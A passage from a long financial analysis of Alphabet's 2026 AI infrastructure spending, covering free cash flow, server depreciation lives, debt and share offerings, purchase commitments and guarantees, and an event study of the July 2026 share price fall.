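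Investments in customers can make free cash flow look better. If Alphabet buys new shares in Anthropic and Anthropic spends part of the money on Google Cloud, free cash flow excludes the share purchase but includes Anthropic's payments, which count toward operating cash flow. The size of this effect is unclear. The payments are real revenue for computing that Google supplied, but payments from a customer that Alphabet does not fund would be stronger evidence that the data centers can earn back their cost.

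Pay in shares has a similar effect. It reduces profit but uses no cash when the company grants it, so Alphabet added back $14.7 billion for it when calculating first-half operating cash flow. Alphabet also made $12.1 billion of net cash payments connected with employees' share awards, which it classified as financing. If those payments counted against free cash flow, the first-half figure would have been negative too, at minus $7.8 billion.

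### The full year

Alphabet's operating cash flow for the first nine months of 2026 was $127.1 billion, 13% more than a year earlier, and its capex was $132.0 billion. It still has to spend $63–73 billion in the fourth quarter to reach its guidance. Free cash flow for the whole year would therefore be positive only if fourth-quarter operating cash flow exceeded $68–78 billion, depending on where in the range capex ends up. That would be 30% to 49% more than in the fourth quarter of 2025, when it was about $52.4 billion.

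| Operating cash flow in Q4 2026 | Assumption | 2026 free cash flow if capex is $195 billion | 2026 free cash flow if capex is $205 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $42.3 billion | Same as Q3 2026 | –$25.6 billion | –$35.6 billion |
| $52.4 billion | Same as Q4 2025 | –$15.5 billion | –$25.5 billion |
| $59.2 billion | 13% above Q4 2025 | –$8.7 billion | –$18.7 billion |

The last row is the most reasonable of the three, because a different calculation gives nearly the same operating cash flow. Alphabet generated $59.7 billion before working capital changes in the third quarter. Operating cash flow would equal that in the fourth if Alphabet generated the same amount again and working capital neither absorbed nor released cash. Holiday advertising could raise it, while more inventory would lower it. To break even for the year with capex at the bottom of the range, Alphabet would still need working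 capital to release about $8 billion, whereas working capital absorbed $30.5 billion in the first nine months.

Alphabet's free cash flow for 2026 will therefore very likely be negative if the company meets its guidance. The easiest way to avoid that would be to spend less. If operating cash flow is $59.2 billion in the fourth quarter, free cash flow for the year would break even at capital spending of about $186 billion, $9 billion below the bottom of its guidance. Late deliveries or payments could lower 2026 spending that far, but Alphabet would then have to pay those bills in 2027.

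### A growing investment and a failing one

Negative free cash flow means that Alphabet's capital spending exceeds the cash its businesses generate. It does not mean that those businesses are losing money or that Alphabet is about to run out of cash. The company had $242.5 billion of cash and marketable securities at the end of June, much of it from borrowing and share sales earlier in the year. Of that, $80.0 billion was in SpaceX shares under short-term restrictions. The other $162.5 billion would cover a shortfall of $9.1 billion a quarter for more than four years, if Alphabet made no acquisitions and its capital spending stopped rising.

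After the July results, Morningstar expected free cash flow to stay negative for some time and advised investors to look instead at the returns Alphabet was earning on AI. Lango similarly described the October figures as a "how do we pay for it" problem and not a "nobody wants it" problem. There is good reason to look past a negative quarter or two, because free cash flow subtracts the full price of a server when Alphabet pays for it, whereas customers pay to use it over several years. But free cash flow would also fall at first if the server never found enough customers, so the case for the investment has to rest on other evidence, such as cloud sales.

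Suppose Millbrook has just bought its $60 million of servers and has free cash flow of minus $20 million. In the second year, either customers use all the servers and Millbrook orders more, or many sit idle and Millbrook stops buying.

| Millbrook, in millions | Year 1 | Year 2, servers full | Year 2, many servers idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cash flow | $40 | $65 | $42 |
| Capex | $60 | $80 | $0 |
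| Free cash flow | –$20 | –$15 | $42 |

The first year is identical in both cases. In the second year, free cash flow is much higher in the case where the investment failed. Alphabet could also make its free cash flow positive by cutting capex sharply, though its signed purchase contracts limit how quickly it could do so. A return to positive free cash flow would be a good sign for the investment only if operating cash flow had grown enough to produce it.

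Between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, Alphabet's cash from operations before working capital grew by $15.1 billion, while its quarterly capex grew by $27.4 billion. Some of that gap is inevitable while buildings are unfinished and new servers have yet to bring in a full year's revenue. But Alphabet expects capex to rise significantly again in 2027, and free cash flow will improve only if operating cash flow rises by more dollars than capex does. Delivering TPU systems should help by turning inventory back into cash, but $13.3 billion of inventory at cost is small compared with a capex budget of around $200 billion.

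## Depreciation: when the spending reaches reported profit

Alphabet spent $51.4 billion on long-lived assets in the third quarter of 2026 but charged only $8.4 billion of depreciation against its profit. Most of the difference is due to timing. Alphabet does not depreciate land, but nearly everything else it buys will eventually reduce profit by about what it cost. Most of the 2026 spending will reduce profit in 2027 and later years.

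### From payment to charge

Alphabet, like Millbrook, uses straight-line depreciation, an equal charge for each year of an asset's life. Its 2025 annual report lists lives of six years for servers and network equipment and seven to 40 years for buildings. Depreciation starts when an asset is ready for use. Until then, the asset stays in the accounts at full cost under "assets not yet in service", which many other companies call "construction in progress".

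Suppose Millbrook pays $60 million for servers in October 2026 and finishes installing them at the end of March 2027. If the servers have a six-year life, Millbrook charges $2.5 million in depreciation each quarter from April 2027.

| Millbrook's servers, in millions | 2026 | 2027 | Each year, 2028–2032 | 2033 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash paid | $60 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Depreciation | $0 | $7.5 | $10 | $2.5 |

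The purchase reduces free cash flow by $60 million in 2026 but doesn't affect that year's profit. From April 2027, depreciation on the servers reduces profit every quarter, whether or not anyone rents them.

Some of Alphabet's interest will also reach operating profit later, as depreciation. When a company borrows while it is building, accounting rules let it add part of the interest to the cost of the unfinished assets. Alphabet added $628 million in the first half of 2026, up from $171 million a year earlier.

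### The charge so far

Depreciation has grown quickly since 2023, but capex has grown much faster.

| Period | Capex | Depreciation | Capex per dollar of depreciation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $32.3 billion | $11.9 billion | $2.70 |
| 2024 | $52.5 billion | $15.3 billion | $3.43 |
| 2025 | $91.4 billion | $21.1 billion | $4.33 |
| January–September 2026 | $132.0 billion | $22.0 billion | $6.01 |

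Alphabet's depreciation was $13.6 billion in the first half of 2026, or an average of $6.8 billion a quarter, up 43% from a year earlier. In the third quarter it was $8.4 billion, up 49% from a year earlier, Rijo reported. The nine-month total exceeded that for all of 2025. The figures would be slightly higher if Alphabet had not stopped depreciating GFiber's equipment after agreeing in March to move the home internet business into a new company.

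Higher depreciation has so far slowed profit growth. Excluding the European fines in both quarters, operating income grew about 20% between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, while operating income before depreciation grew about 24%.

Alphabet warned on its October 2025 earnings call that infrastructure spending would keep weighing on profit through higher depreciation and data center operating costs such as energy, according to The Motley Fool's *Alphabet (GOOGL) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). Both costs mostly begin when a server enters service. If customers don't use the server, it consumes less electricity, but its depreciation stays the same.

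Depreciation will keep rising as Alphabet brings more equipment and buildings into service. Alphabet (2026) listed $122.8 billion of assets not yet in service at the end of June, up from $78.6 billion six months earlier. The June total was 38% of the value of all its property and equipment. It includes some equipment that Alphabet had received but not paid for, so not all of it had been counted in capex.

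A rough estimate of the depreciation on those assets depends on the share that is servers and network equipment. If that share is 60%, as it is among the data center assets already in use, and the rest is buildings with a 25-year life, the $122.8 billion would add about $14 billion a year. The share is probably lower, because buildings take longer to finish than servers do to install. At 30%, the addition would be about $10 billion. Either amount is large compared with the third-quarter charge, which is $33.5 billion annualized, although that charge already includes depreciation on any assets that entered service between July and September.

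The delay also makes 2026 profit a poor guide to the cost of 2026 spending. Suppose Alphabet reaches the $200 billion midpoint of its guidance, spends 60% of each quarter's capex on servers, and puts them into service at the start of the next quarter. The 2026 servers would cost $120 billion and add about $6 billion to depreciation in 2026 and $20 billion in 2027.

### What $200 billion adds under different lives

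The $20 billion depends on the assumption that servers last six years. If Alphabet assumed five years, the yearly charge on the same servers would be $24 billion. It would be $30 billion over four years and $40 billion over three.

Buildings add much less depreciation each year because they last longer. The other $80 billion, spread over 25 years, adds $3.2 billion a year. By comparison, Alphabet's operating income is about $40 billion a quarter, or $160 billion a year.

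| Assumed life of servers | Yearly charge on servers | Yearly charge including buildings | Charge per quarter | Compared with $160 billion of operating income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six years | $20 billion | $23.2 billion | $5.8 billion | 14.5% |
| Five years | $24 billion | $27.2 billion | $6.8 billion | 17.0% |
| Four years | $30 billion | $33.2 billion | $8.3 billion | 20.8% |
| Three years | $40 billion | $43.2 billion | $10.8 billion | 27.0% |

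These percentages do not mean that Alphabet's profit will fall by 14.5% or 27%. Current operating income already includes depreciation on the 2026 equipment that is in use, and the table leaves out the revenue that the remaining equipment will bring in. It also leaves out the drop in depreciation as older equipment becomes fully depreciated. That drop will be small for several years because Alphabet spent far less on the equipment now reaching the end of its six-year depreciation period.

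The 60/40 split also groups networking equipment with the buildings. Using October's 65% share for servers and networking equipment together, annual depreciation with a six-year equipment life would be $24.5 billion instead of $23.2 billion. Some of the remaining spending is on land, which isn't depreciated. The example also treats all $200 billion as technical infrastructure, although a small part goes to offices and other things.

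The assumed life of servers matters more than one year's purchases suggest, because Alphabet will keep buying them. If it bought $120 billion of servers at the start of every year, depreciation on them in the third year would be $60 billion with a six-year life and $120 billion with a three-year life. The $60 billion gap is more than a third of Alphabet's current yearly operating income. The gap would then narrow, and from the sixth year depreciation would be $120 billion in both cases. A company that assumes too long a life therefore overstates its profit most when its spending is growing or has recently grown, as is the case at Alphabet now.

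### The dispute over useful lives

Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against the American housing market before the 2008 financial crisis, argued in a November 2025 post on X that the hyperscalers were doing this. He wrote that they were buying Nvidia chips with a product cycle of two to three years while extending the lives they assumed for computing equipment. He estimated that they would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, which would overstate Oracle's 2028 profit by about 27% and Meta's by about 21%.

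Alphabet has twice extended the period over which it depreciates servers, from three years to four at the start of 2021 and to six at the start of 2023. The second change, which also covered network equipment, reduced depreciation in 2023 by $3.9 billion. Without it, that year's operating income of $84.3 billion would have been almost 5% lower.

Burry called the practice a common kind of fraud. That goes too far for Alphabet, which publishes the asset lives it assumes and the effect of changing them, so any investor can redo the calculation with a shorter life. Its auditor, Ernst & Young, approved the 2025 accounts without reservation and singled out only the cost of legal claims as especially difficult to judge. The auditor's approval means that six years is a defensible estimate, but it cannot guarantee that chips bought in 2026 will still be worth running in 2032.

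The other hyperscalers depreciate their servers over different periods. Amazon extended its server life from five years to six in 2024, then went back to five for some of its servers and networking equipment from January 2025. It cited the faster pace of technology, particularly in AI, and expected the change to reduce its 2025 operating income by about $0.7 billion. In the same month, Meta lengthened the life of most of its servers to five and a half years, which it expected to cut its 2025 depreciation by about $2.9 billion.

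The two moves left Meta and Amazon only half a year apart, at 5.5 and five years, and Alphabet's six years is longer than either. If Alphabet used Meta's figure, the yearly charge on $120 billion of servers would rise from $20 billion to $21.8 billion. Amazon's figure would raise it to $24 billion. Neither change would much affect the case for the investment, but Burry's estimate of two to three years would. The dispute is therefore mainly about whether all the hyperscalers' estimates are too long.

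### A shorter accounting life and a shorter real one

Changing the assumed life of a server moves profit between years but does not affect how long the server works, what customers pay for it or how much cash Alphabet has. If a server becomes obsolete early, however, its owner loses income it expected to earn.

Suppose Millbrook's $60 million of servers bring in $40 million a year after running costs for as long as customers want them. Its accountants may assume that this will be six years or four, and it may turn out to be either.

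| Millbrook's operating income, in millions | Each of years 1–4 | Write-off at the end of year 4 | Each of years 5–6 | Six-year total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes six years, servers last six | $30 | $0 | $30 | $180 |
| Assumes four years, servers last six | $25 | $0 | $40 | $180 |
| Assumes six years, servers last four | $30 | –$20 | $0 | $100 |
| Assumes four years, servers last four | $25 | $0 | $0 | $100 |

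Total profit is $80 million lower if the servers last four years instead of six, because they earn no cash in the last two years. The lifespan the accountants assume doesn't affect that total. If Millbrook assumes six years, its reported profit for the first four years is the same in either case. Similarly, healthy profits at Alphabet in 2026 and 2027 would be consistent with Burry being right, because the loss would appear only when rents fell or Alphabet wrote off equipment early.

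Google Cloud's widening margin cannot settle the matter either, because the unit's depreciation depends on the same assumed useful lives. Alphabet allocates the depreciation of shared data centers to its businesses, generally according to how much they use.

Equipment usually loses value gradually. Its rent falls as better chips arrive, but it stays in use as long as the rent exceeds the cost of electricity and upkeep. A new generation of chips does not by itself make the old one unprofitable to run, so a two-to-three-year product cycle is weak evidence for a two-to-three-year useful life. But if rents decline steadily, a server earns most of its money early. Straight-line depreciation over six years, which charges the same amount each year, then makes the first years look too profitable even when six years is the right useful life.

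Scarce electricity could shorten servers' useful lives further. If a data center has no spare power and new chips do three times as much work per unit of electricity, keeping the old chips means turning away business that new ones could serve. Replacing a server may then make sense even if it still covers its running costs.

### How older chips are holding up

The usual reply to Burry is that companies move aging chips to less demanding work. The newest chips train the largest models, while older ones process users' requests, run smaller models or handle ordinary computing. Nvidia told analysts in November 2025 that its customers depreciate its chips over four to six years because that is how long they use them. Its finance chief, Colette Kress, added that A100 chips shipped about six years earlier were still fully in use. Amin Vahdat, who leads Google's AI infrastructure, said in late 2025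 that the company's seven- and eight-year-old TPUs were also fully in use.

Vahdat's statement is the most relevant to Alphabet, because it concerns the company's own chips and a period longer than six years. But a chip can be in use and still be worth less than the accounts assume. Google may use an old TPU for internal work that it would not pay much to have done elsewhere. Google also owned far fewer chips when it bought the oldest ones, so it needed a much smaller amount of undemanding work to fill them than it will need for the servers it is buying now.

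Rental prices are better evidence because they show what someone else will pay for the work. CoreWeave said in August 2026 that older chips were renting for at least as much as they had years earlier, which is hard to reconcile with a life of two or three years. The shortage has kept older chips far more valuable than Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, suggested in March 2025, when he joked that nobody would take the company's Hopper chips even as a gift once their successor, Blackwell, was shipping in volume. CoreWeave has an interest in saying that older chips hold their value, since it also depreciates its equipment over six years, but it rents out large numbers of chips and is well placed to know their price.

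The 2026 evidence therefore counts against applying Burry's figure to chips bought up to about 2023. It is much weaker evidence about the servers Alphabet is buying now, because the shortage that keeps older chips expensive may be over by the time those servers are three or four years old.

Google's five-year contracts would protect Alphabet from part of a fall in prices, but the servers Google uses for Search, its own models and short-term customers have no such protection. If those servers became obsolete after three or four years, Alphabet would have to replace them early and keep its capital spending high just to maintain the same business.

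## Debt, new shares and contracts: how the plan is paid for

On the July earnings call, Ashkenazi said Alphabet pays for its investments first with operating cash flow, then with debt, and last with equity (new shares). Equity comes last because it is the most expensive source of money if the data centers do well. Alphabet never has to repay new shareholders, but they own part of all its future profit, while lenders receive only fixed interest and their money back.

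In the first half of 2026, Alphabet raised almost as much from new shares as from net borrowing. The amounts below are from the cash flow statement it filed in July, with small differences due to rounding.

| Source of cash, January–June 2026 | Billions | Use of cash | Billions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cash flow | $84.9 | Capex | $80.6 |
| Borrowing, minus repayments | $51.0 | Acquisitions and intangible assets | $33.7 |
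| New shares | $49.6 | Stakes in private companies and similar, minus sales | $20.4 |
| Sale of stakes in subsidiaries | $3.8 | Payments connected with employees' share awards | $12.1 |
| | | Dividends | $5.2 |
| | | Other | $2.2 |
| | | Added to cash and marketable securities | $35.0 |
| Total | $189.2 | Total | $189.2 |

Operating cash flow covered the capex, so Alphabet needed outside money mainly to build up its reserves and buy companies, chiefly the security firm Wiz for $29.5 billion. But in the third quarter, operating cash flow covered only 82% of capex, leaving a gap of $9.1 billion. Rijo reports that Alphabet sold $28.7 billion of bonds and $12.4 billion of shares that quarter, together four and a half times the gap.

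Alphabet's operating cash flow still equaled 96% of its capex over the first nine months of 2026, so Lango overstated the change when writing, in an October note that Gerut quotes, that the company was now paying for AI "with shareholders' money instead of its own cash". But that percentage is falling, and the capex increase planned for 2027 may lower it further.

### Debt and the reserves behind it

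At the end of June, Alphabet had $98.2 billion of long-term debt, up from $46.5 billion six months earlier, plus $2.0 billion due within a year. *Alphabet borrows $100bn to pay for AI investments* (Saran, 2026) gives the debt as $16 billion before the borrowing began. This fits the company's statement in June that it had raised more than $85 billion of debt over the previous year, bringing the total to over $100 billion. The notes sold in the third quarter would take the total close to $130 billion, before any repayments.

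Alphabet borrowed in six currencies in the first half of 2026. Its $20.0 billion of dollar notes pay 4.80% on average and run for an average of 15 years. Notes in Swiss francs pay only 1.06%, while some of the sterling notes pay 6.125% and mature in 2126. Nearly all the debt has a fixed rate, so higher interest rates would raise the cost of new borrowing but hardly affect the cost of existing debt. Little of the debt is due soon, so the company is also under no pressure to refinance.

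Alphabet incurred $1.6 billion of interest in the second quarter, including interest it added to the cost of unfinished buildings and equipment. That was more than four times the amount a year earlier, but only 4% of operating income. Alphabet could therefore carry considerably more debt, as long as Search and its other established businesses keep earning what they earn now.

Against this debt, Alphabet held $242.5 billion of cash and marketable securities at the end of June, but $87.1 billion of that was shares, mostly the restricted SpaceX shares. The other $155.4 billion was cash, bonds and similar holdings.

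| In billions | End of 2025 | End of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cash and marketable securities | $126.8 | $242.5 |
| Minus shares | $6.3 | $87.1 |
| Minus debt, including the part due within a year | $48.5 | $100.2 |
| What remains | $72.0 | $55.2 |

Total reserves almost doubled in six months, but the amount left after subtracting shares and debt fell by nearly $17 billion. Without the $49.6 billion from the shares Alphabet sold in June, that amount would have been less than $6 billion. Alphabet's finances remained strong because of past profits and money from new shareholders, but its current cash flow was no longer adding to its reserves.

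### The $84.8 billion share offering

Alphabet (2026) announced $80 billion of share offerings on 1 June and increased them to $84.75 billion within two days, according to *Alphabet Upsizes Equity Offering to $85 Billion for AI Spending* (2026). The banks handling the sale then used their option to buy more shares. Cleary Gottlieb's *Alphabet in Upsized $90 Billion Equity Offerings* (2026) puts the total, including these shares, at $90 billion. Alphabet had received little more than half of that by the end of June.

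| In billions | Announced 1 June | Enlarged offering | Received by 30 June, after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shares sold to the public | $15 | $18 | $20.5 |
| Preferred stock that converts into ordinary shares | $15 | $16.75 | $19.0 |
| Ordinary shares sold to Berkshire Hathaway | $10 | $10 | $10.0 |
| At-the-market program | $40 | $40 | $0 |
| Total | $80 | $84.75 | $49.6 |

The Next Web's *Alphabet just raised $85 billion for AI* calls the fundraising the largest equity offering in history. The $85 billion includes the $40 billion at-the-market program, which lets Alphabet sell shares gradually on the stock exchange at the day's market price. Alphabet had not sold any shares under the program when the article appeared, and it has no obligation to sell any.

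Berkshire Hathaway, the American investment company, paid $351.81 for each Class A (voting) share and $348.20 for each Class C (non-voting) share. The public paid about 1% more. Berkshire's purchase shows that a large investor was willing to buy at close to the market price, but it came seven weeks before Alphabet raised its capital spending guidance in July.

The preferred stock pays a dividend of 6.25% a year, or about $1.2 billion in total, until it converts into ordinary shares around 15 May 2029. Alphabet can pay the dividend in cash or in shares. Each $1,000 of the version linked to Class A shares converts into 2.816 shares if the share price at the time is about $355 or lower, and 2.252 if it is about $444 or higher. Between those prices, the investor receives shares worth $1,000. The investor's shares would be worth $845 at a price of $300 and $1,126 at a price of $500. In exchange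 for the dividend, the investor bears any fall in the price and gives up the first 25% of any rise.

Alphabet also paid $1.0 billion for options known as capped calls. If its share price is high enough in 2029, it will get back some of the shares it has to issue. The benefit stops growing once a Class A share reaches about $533, 50% above the June offering price.

### What dilution costs existing shareholders

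Selling new shares dilutes existing shareholders, because each old share then represents a smaller part of the company. Suppose a company called Millbrook has 10 million shares and an annual profit of $30 million, or $3.00 a share. It sells 1 million new shares at $40 each to buy servers. Someone who owned 10% of the company now owns 9.1%, and until Millbrook invests the money, profit per share is $2.73. The $40 million has to earn $3 million a year, or 7.5%, to bring profit per share back to $3.00. If the servers earn more than that, the old shareholders gain despite owning a smaller part of the company.

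Alphabet has diluted its shareholders only slightly so far. It sold about 86 million ordinary shares in June, 0.7% of the total. The preferred stock will add another 44–54 million in 2029, before any reduction from the capped calls, bringing the combined dilution to a little over 1%.

The end of share buybacks has affected the share count about as much. When a company buys back shares, it gives cash to the shareholders who sell, and each remaining share represents a larger part of the company. Alphabet spent $28.3 billion on buybacks in the first half of 2025, and its share count fell by 0.9%. It bought back nothing in the first nine months of 2026, although it was still authorized to buy another $69.5 billion of shares. Its share count rose by 1.2% in the first half of 2026, partly because buybacks no longer offset the new shares issued to employees. The company still pays a quarterly dividend.

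Stopping buybacks also freed up a lot of money. At the pace of early 2025, nine months of buybacks would have cost about $42 billion, more than Alphabet raised from notes and shares together in the third quarter of 2026.

### Where the third-quarter share sales came from

The $12.4 billion of shares sold in the third quarter almost certainly came from the at-the-market program, because the other offerings closed on 4 and 5 June and Alphabet had planned to start selling through the program in the third quarter. That would leave about $27.6 billion of the program's $40 billion unsold. Ashkenazi said in July that Alphabet had no plans to return to the equity market beyond this program, and the third-quarter sales are consistent with that.

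Alphabet expected to use about $30 billion from the program to cover taxes on employees' share awards in 2026. Morningstar's *Alphabet raises $80 billion for AI efforts* treats this as an administrative change and considers $50 billion the figure that matters to investors. If an employee is due 100 shares and owes tax equal to the value of 40, Alphabet gives the employee 60 shares and pays the tax in cash, as it did before. It now also sells 40 new shares on the market to recover the cash, so the award adds 100 shares to the total instead of 60.

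Morningstar is right that Alphabet isn't raising this $30 billion specifically for data centers. But the company ends the year with $30 billion more cash, and more shares outstanding, than under the old method. For existing shareholders, the effect is the same as if Alphabet had paid the taxes from its own cash and sold $30 billion of shares to pay for servers.

### Contracts for later years

Much of what Alphabet has agreed to pay for does not yet appear in its debt or capex. Rijo reports that in its October filing the company listed $924.4 billion of purchase commitments, $130.5 billion of leases that had not started, and $98.5 billion of backstops and guarantees, under which it would have to pay if another company failed to. The table's descriptions follow the terms in the July filing.

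| Obligation | End of June | End of September | When it becomes a cost | Whether Alphabet can cancel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase commitments | $707.0 billion or $811.0 billion, depending on what is included | $924.4 billion | As suppliers deliver, then over the life of any equipment | Mostly fixed or guaranteed amounts; energy contracts carry substantial termination fees |
| Leases not yet started | $85.2 billion | $130.5 billion | Over the lease, once the site is available | Not during the minimum term of one to 26 years |
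| Backstops and guarantees | $51.4 billion | $98.5 billion | Only if the other company fails to pay | In some cases, by making a termination payment |

Most of the purchase commitments are long-term agreements with suppliers of data center equipment and of components for the TPU systems that Google sells. The rest includes electricity and content. Content is a small part, at $7.7 billion in the note *Commitments and Contingencies* in the 2025 annual report.

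Signing a supply contract has no immediate effect on profit or cash flow. Google records payments for its own servers as capex and later as depreciation, while it counts parts for TPU systems as inventory until it delivers the systems. It records electricity as an expense when it receives it, but many energy contracts require Google to pay for a minimum amount even if it uses less. Adding the $924.4 billion to Alphabet's capex forecasts would therefore count much of the spending twice.

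Alphabet expects that it will generally fulfill the supply contracts by 2030, but some energy contracts run until 2054. In June it classed $200.7 billion of the $811.0 billion in commitments as short-term, which was more than its operating cash flow of $185.7 billion for the previous twelve months. The two figures are not fully comparable, because operating cash flow is what remains after Alphabet has paid for things like electricity and inventory. Still, the size of the short-term commitments suggests that Alphabet will keep borrowing. The company says it expects to have enough money for the foreseeable future, but that includes cash from financing.

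Alphabet's purchase commitments grew by nearly $500 billion in the three months to June, according to 华尔街见闻's *谷歌未来支出承诺飙升至8110亿美元*, a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg report. Chang (2026), in *Alphabet's purchase commitments surge past US$800 billion amid AI infrastructure expansion*, describes the increase as a push to secure capacity for the long term. Faster deliveries may explain much of the $15 billion that Alphabet added to its 2026 capex guidance in July, but they cannot explain hundreds of billions of dollars in new orders. Alphabet clearly plans to buy much more equipment in later years, though some of the increase in commitments may come from ordering further ahead during a shortage.

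Alphabet's commitments to buy from suppliers now exceed its backlog, the amount customers have committed to buy from it. At the end of March, its commitments were a little over $300 billion and Cloud's backlog was over $460 billion. By June, commitments had reached $811.0 billion, against a total backlog of $519.5 billion. The comparison is rough because Google will use much of the equipment itself, and because revenue has to cover more than equipment. But it shows that Alphabet is relying on demand that is not yet under contract, and it cannot simply cut its spending if that demand does not appear.

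### The $1.08 trillion total

Rijo's article also gives a total of $1.08 trillion for Alphabet's commitments, but the three amounts from the October filing add up to $1.15 trillion, or $1.05 trillion without the guarantees.

The July filing, in which Alphabet published two totals for purchase commitments, suggests an explanation. The smaller total, $707.0 billion, covered contracts with more than a year left to run. The larger, $811.0 billion, also included open purchase orders, which suppliers have yet to fill. If the October filing follows the same pattern, the $924.4 billion figure covers only the longer contracts, and the $1.08 trillion figure adds about $156 billion of open orders and other short-term items.

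Adding the $924.4 billion of purchases, the $130.5 billion of future leases and the $24.3 billion of payments left at the end of June on leases already in progress also gives about $1.08 trillion. The first explanation is more likely, because Rijo describes the contracts worth more than a trillion dollars as agreements to buy chips, servers, electricity and video rights, and does not mention leases.

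The choice of explanation affects both the size of the obligations and how fast they are growing. Under the first explanation, the future leases and the guarantees are additional to the $1.08 trillion, for a total of about $1.3 trillion, and long-term purchase commitments grew by $217 billion in the third quarter, from $707.0 billion to $924.4 billion. If $924.4 billion instead corresponds to June's larger total of $811.0 billion, the increase was $113 billion, which is still more than twice Alphabet's capex for the quarter.

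### Guarantees for other companies' data centers

Most of the guarantees cover rent on data centers owned by other companies. If the tenant stops paying, Alphabet has to pay instead, for up to 15 years in some cases. It can then take over the lease and use the site or rent it to someone else. A smaller group, worth up to $7.6 billion in June, helps energy suppliers buy equipment with long delivery times. If Alphabet has to pay under one of these guarantees, it may receive some of the equipment.

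The maximum Alphabet could have to pay under its guarantees rose from $22.6 billion at the end of 2025 to $51.4 billion in June and $98.5 billion in September. Part of the latest increase was foreseeable, because by June Alphabet had agreed to provide an estimated $24.1 billion of further guarantees once it settled the terms.

Suppose a start-up rents a data center for ten years at $6 million a year, and Millbrook guarantees the rent. Millbrook's maximum exposure starts at $60 million and falls by $6 million with each year's rent the start-up pays.

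| What happens | Start-up pays | New tenant pays | Millbrook pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| The start-up pays for all ten years | $60 million | – | $0 |
| It fails after two years, and a new tenant pays the full rent | $12 million | $48 million | $0 |
| It fails after two years, and a new tenant pays $2 million a year | $12 million | $16 million | $32 million |
| It fails after two years, and nobody wants the site | $12 million | $0 | $48 million |

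The start-up fails in three of the four cases, but Millbrook loses nothing if computing is scarce enough for another tenant to take over at the same rent.

At the end of June, Alphabet valued its obligations under the data center guarantees at $815 million, about 2% of the $43.8 billion maximum. That estimate depends on assumptions about how likely the tenants are to default, and there is little experience with AI companies to base them on. The current shortage of computing capacity supports a low estimate, since Alphabet could probably find another tenant for an empty site or use it itself.

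In a glut, several tenants could fail at once, when other customers would be hard to find. Alphabet could afford to lose a quarter of the $98.5 billion, or about $25 billion, especially if the payments were spread over several years. But the loss would probably come while rents in its own data centers were falling and equipment it had agreed to buy was still arriving.

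## The share price: what the market reaction shows

Alphabet's shares closed at $342.09 on 22 July 2026, shortly before the company published its second-quarter results. They then fell by up to about 5% in after-hours trading. Reports written that evening give smaller figures because the price was still moving. SiliconANGLE reported a fall of more than 2%, and The News International's *Alphabet shares fall as AI spending forecast climbs to $205bn* (2026) reported 4%.

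Alphabet's shares had lost more than 7% by the close on 23 July, according to *Alphabet and Tesla AI spending worries shake tech stocks* (Nordqvist, 2026). *US stocks plunge as Alphabet, Tesla shares tumble, oil prices rise* (闫, 2026) gives the fall as "nearly 7 percent", possibly because Alphabet has two classes of listed shares with slightly different prices. A 7% fall puts the price at about $318.

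Alphabet's shares rarely move that much. FinancialContent's *Why Alphabet (GOOGL) shares are sliding today* (2026) counts only five moves of more than 5% in the year to late October. Ordinary daily variation is therefore unlikely to explain the fall, but many other companies' shares also fell on 23 July.

### Separating Alphabet's fall from the market's

Economists use a method called an event study to estimate how much of a share's move came from a particular piece of news. They look at a period before the news to see how the share usually moves with the wider market, and use that to calculate an expected return for the day:

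expected return = α + β × market return

Here α is the share's average return on a day when the market does not move, and β is the percentage by which the share usually moves when the market moves 1%. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the expected return. If it is much larger than the share's usual daily ups and downs, the news probably caused it.

The simplest version sets α to zero and β to one, which assumes that Alphabet's shares would otherwise have moved by the same percentage as the market. The Nasdaq Composite, an index of companies listed on the Nasdaq exchange, fell 2.15% on 23 July. Subtracting that from Alphabet's 7% fall leaves about 5 percentage points. With a β of 1.2, the remainder would be 4.4 points. The choice of benchmark changes the result more than this change in β does.

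| Benchmark on 23 July | Benchmark's fall | Alphabet's fall beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | 1.2% | 5.8 points |
| Nasdaq Composite | 2.2% | 4.9 points |
| Average of Amazon and Meta | 4.0% | 3.0 points |

None of these benchmarks is independent of Alphabet. The company is part of both indexes, so its fall lowered them, but the effect is small. If Alphabet made up 7% of the Nasdaq, the other companies fell 1.8% on average, and the remainder would be 5.2 points instead of 4.9.

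Tesla's 14.5% fall is a bigger problem for comparing Alphabet with the Nasdaq. Tesla had missed profit forecasts and warned of a "massive capex year" of its own. Its fall lowered the index for reasons that had little to do with Alphabet, so subtracting the index's change from Alphabet's makes Alphabet's fall look less unusual than it was.

Oil and interest rates may have had the opposite effect. Brent crude rose 7% that day to $100.69 a barrel, and the yield on ten-year US government bonds passed 4.7%, the highest since January 2025. Traders put the chance of a rate increase in September at 82%, up from 52% a week earlier. Subtracting the index's move removes these influences only if they hurt Alphabet as much as the average company in the index. They probably hurt it more, because higher rates reduce the present value of distant profits, and a company that is still building earns more of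 its profit later. Industrial shares in the S&P 500 rose 1.8% that day.

Amazon and Meta are a good benchmark for the effect of interest rates, since they should respond to rates much as Alphabet does. But they probably fell partly because of Alphabet's announcement, since investors could infer that its rivals would have to spend more too. Subtracting their fall then removes some of the effect that the event study is meant to measure, so 3 points is probably too low.

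The after-hours fall of up to about 5% is a rough check on the estimate based on the Nasdaq, and the two are close. It came before the next day's rise in oil prices and bond yields. However, few people trade after hours, so those prices are less reliable than the closing price, and Tesla's results, published the same evening, may also have affected them. Still, about 5 percentage points is a reasonable estimate of the fall due to Alphabet's own news.

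### $15 billion of spending and $200 billion of market value

*Google misses Wall Street expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading* (Huamani, 2026) reports third-quarter net income of $26.17 billion, or $2.12 a share, which implies about 12.3 billion shares. At $342.09 a share, Alphabet was worth $4.2 trillion on 22 July. The 7% fall reduced that by about $295 billion. Alphabet fell 5 percentage points more than the Nasdaq, a difference worth a little over $200 billion.

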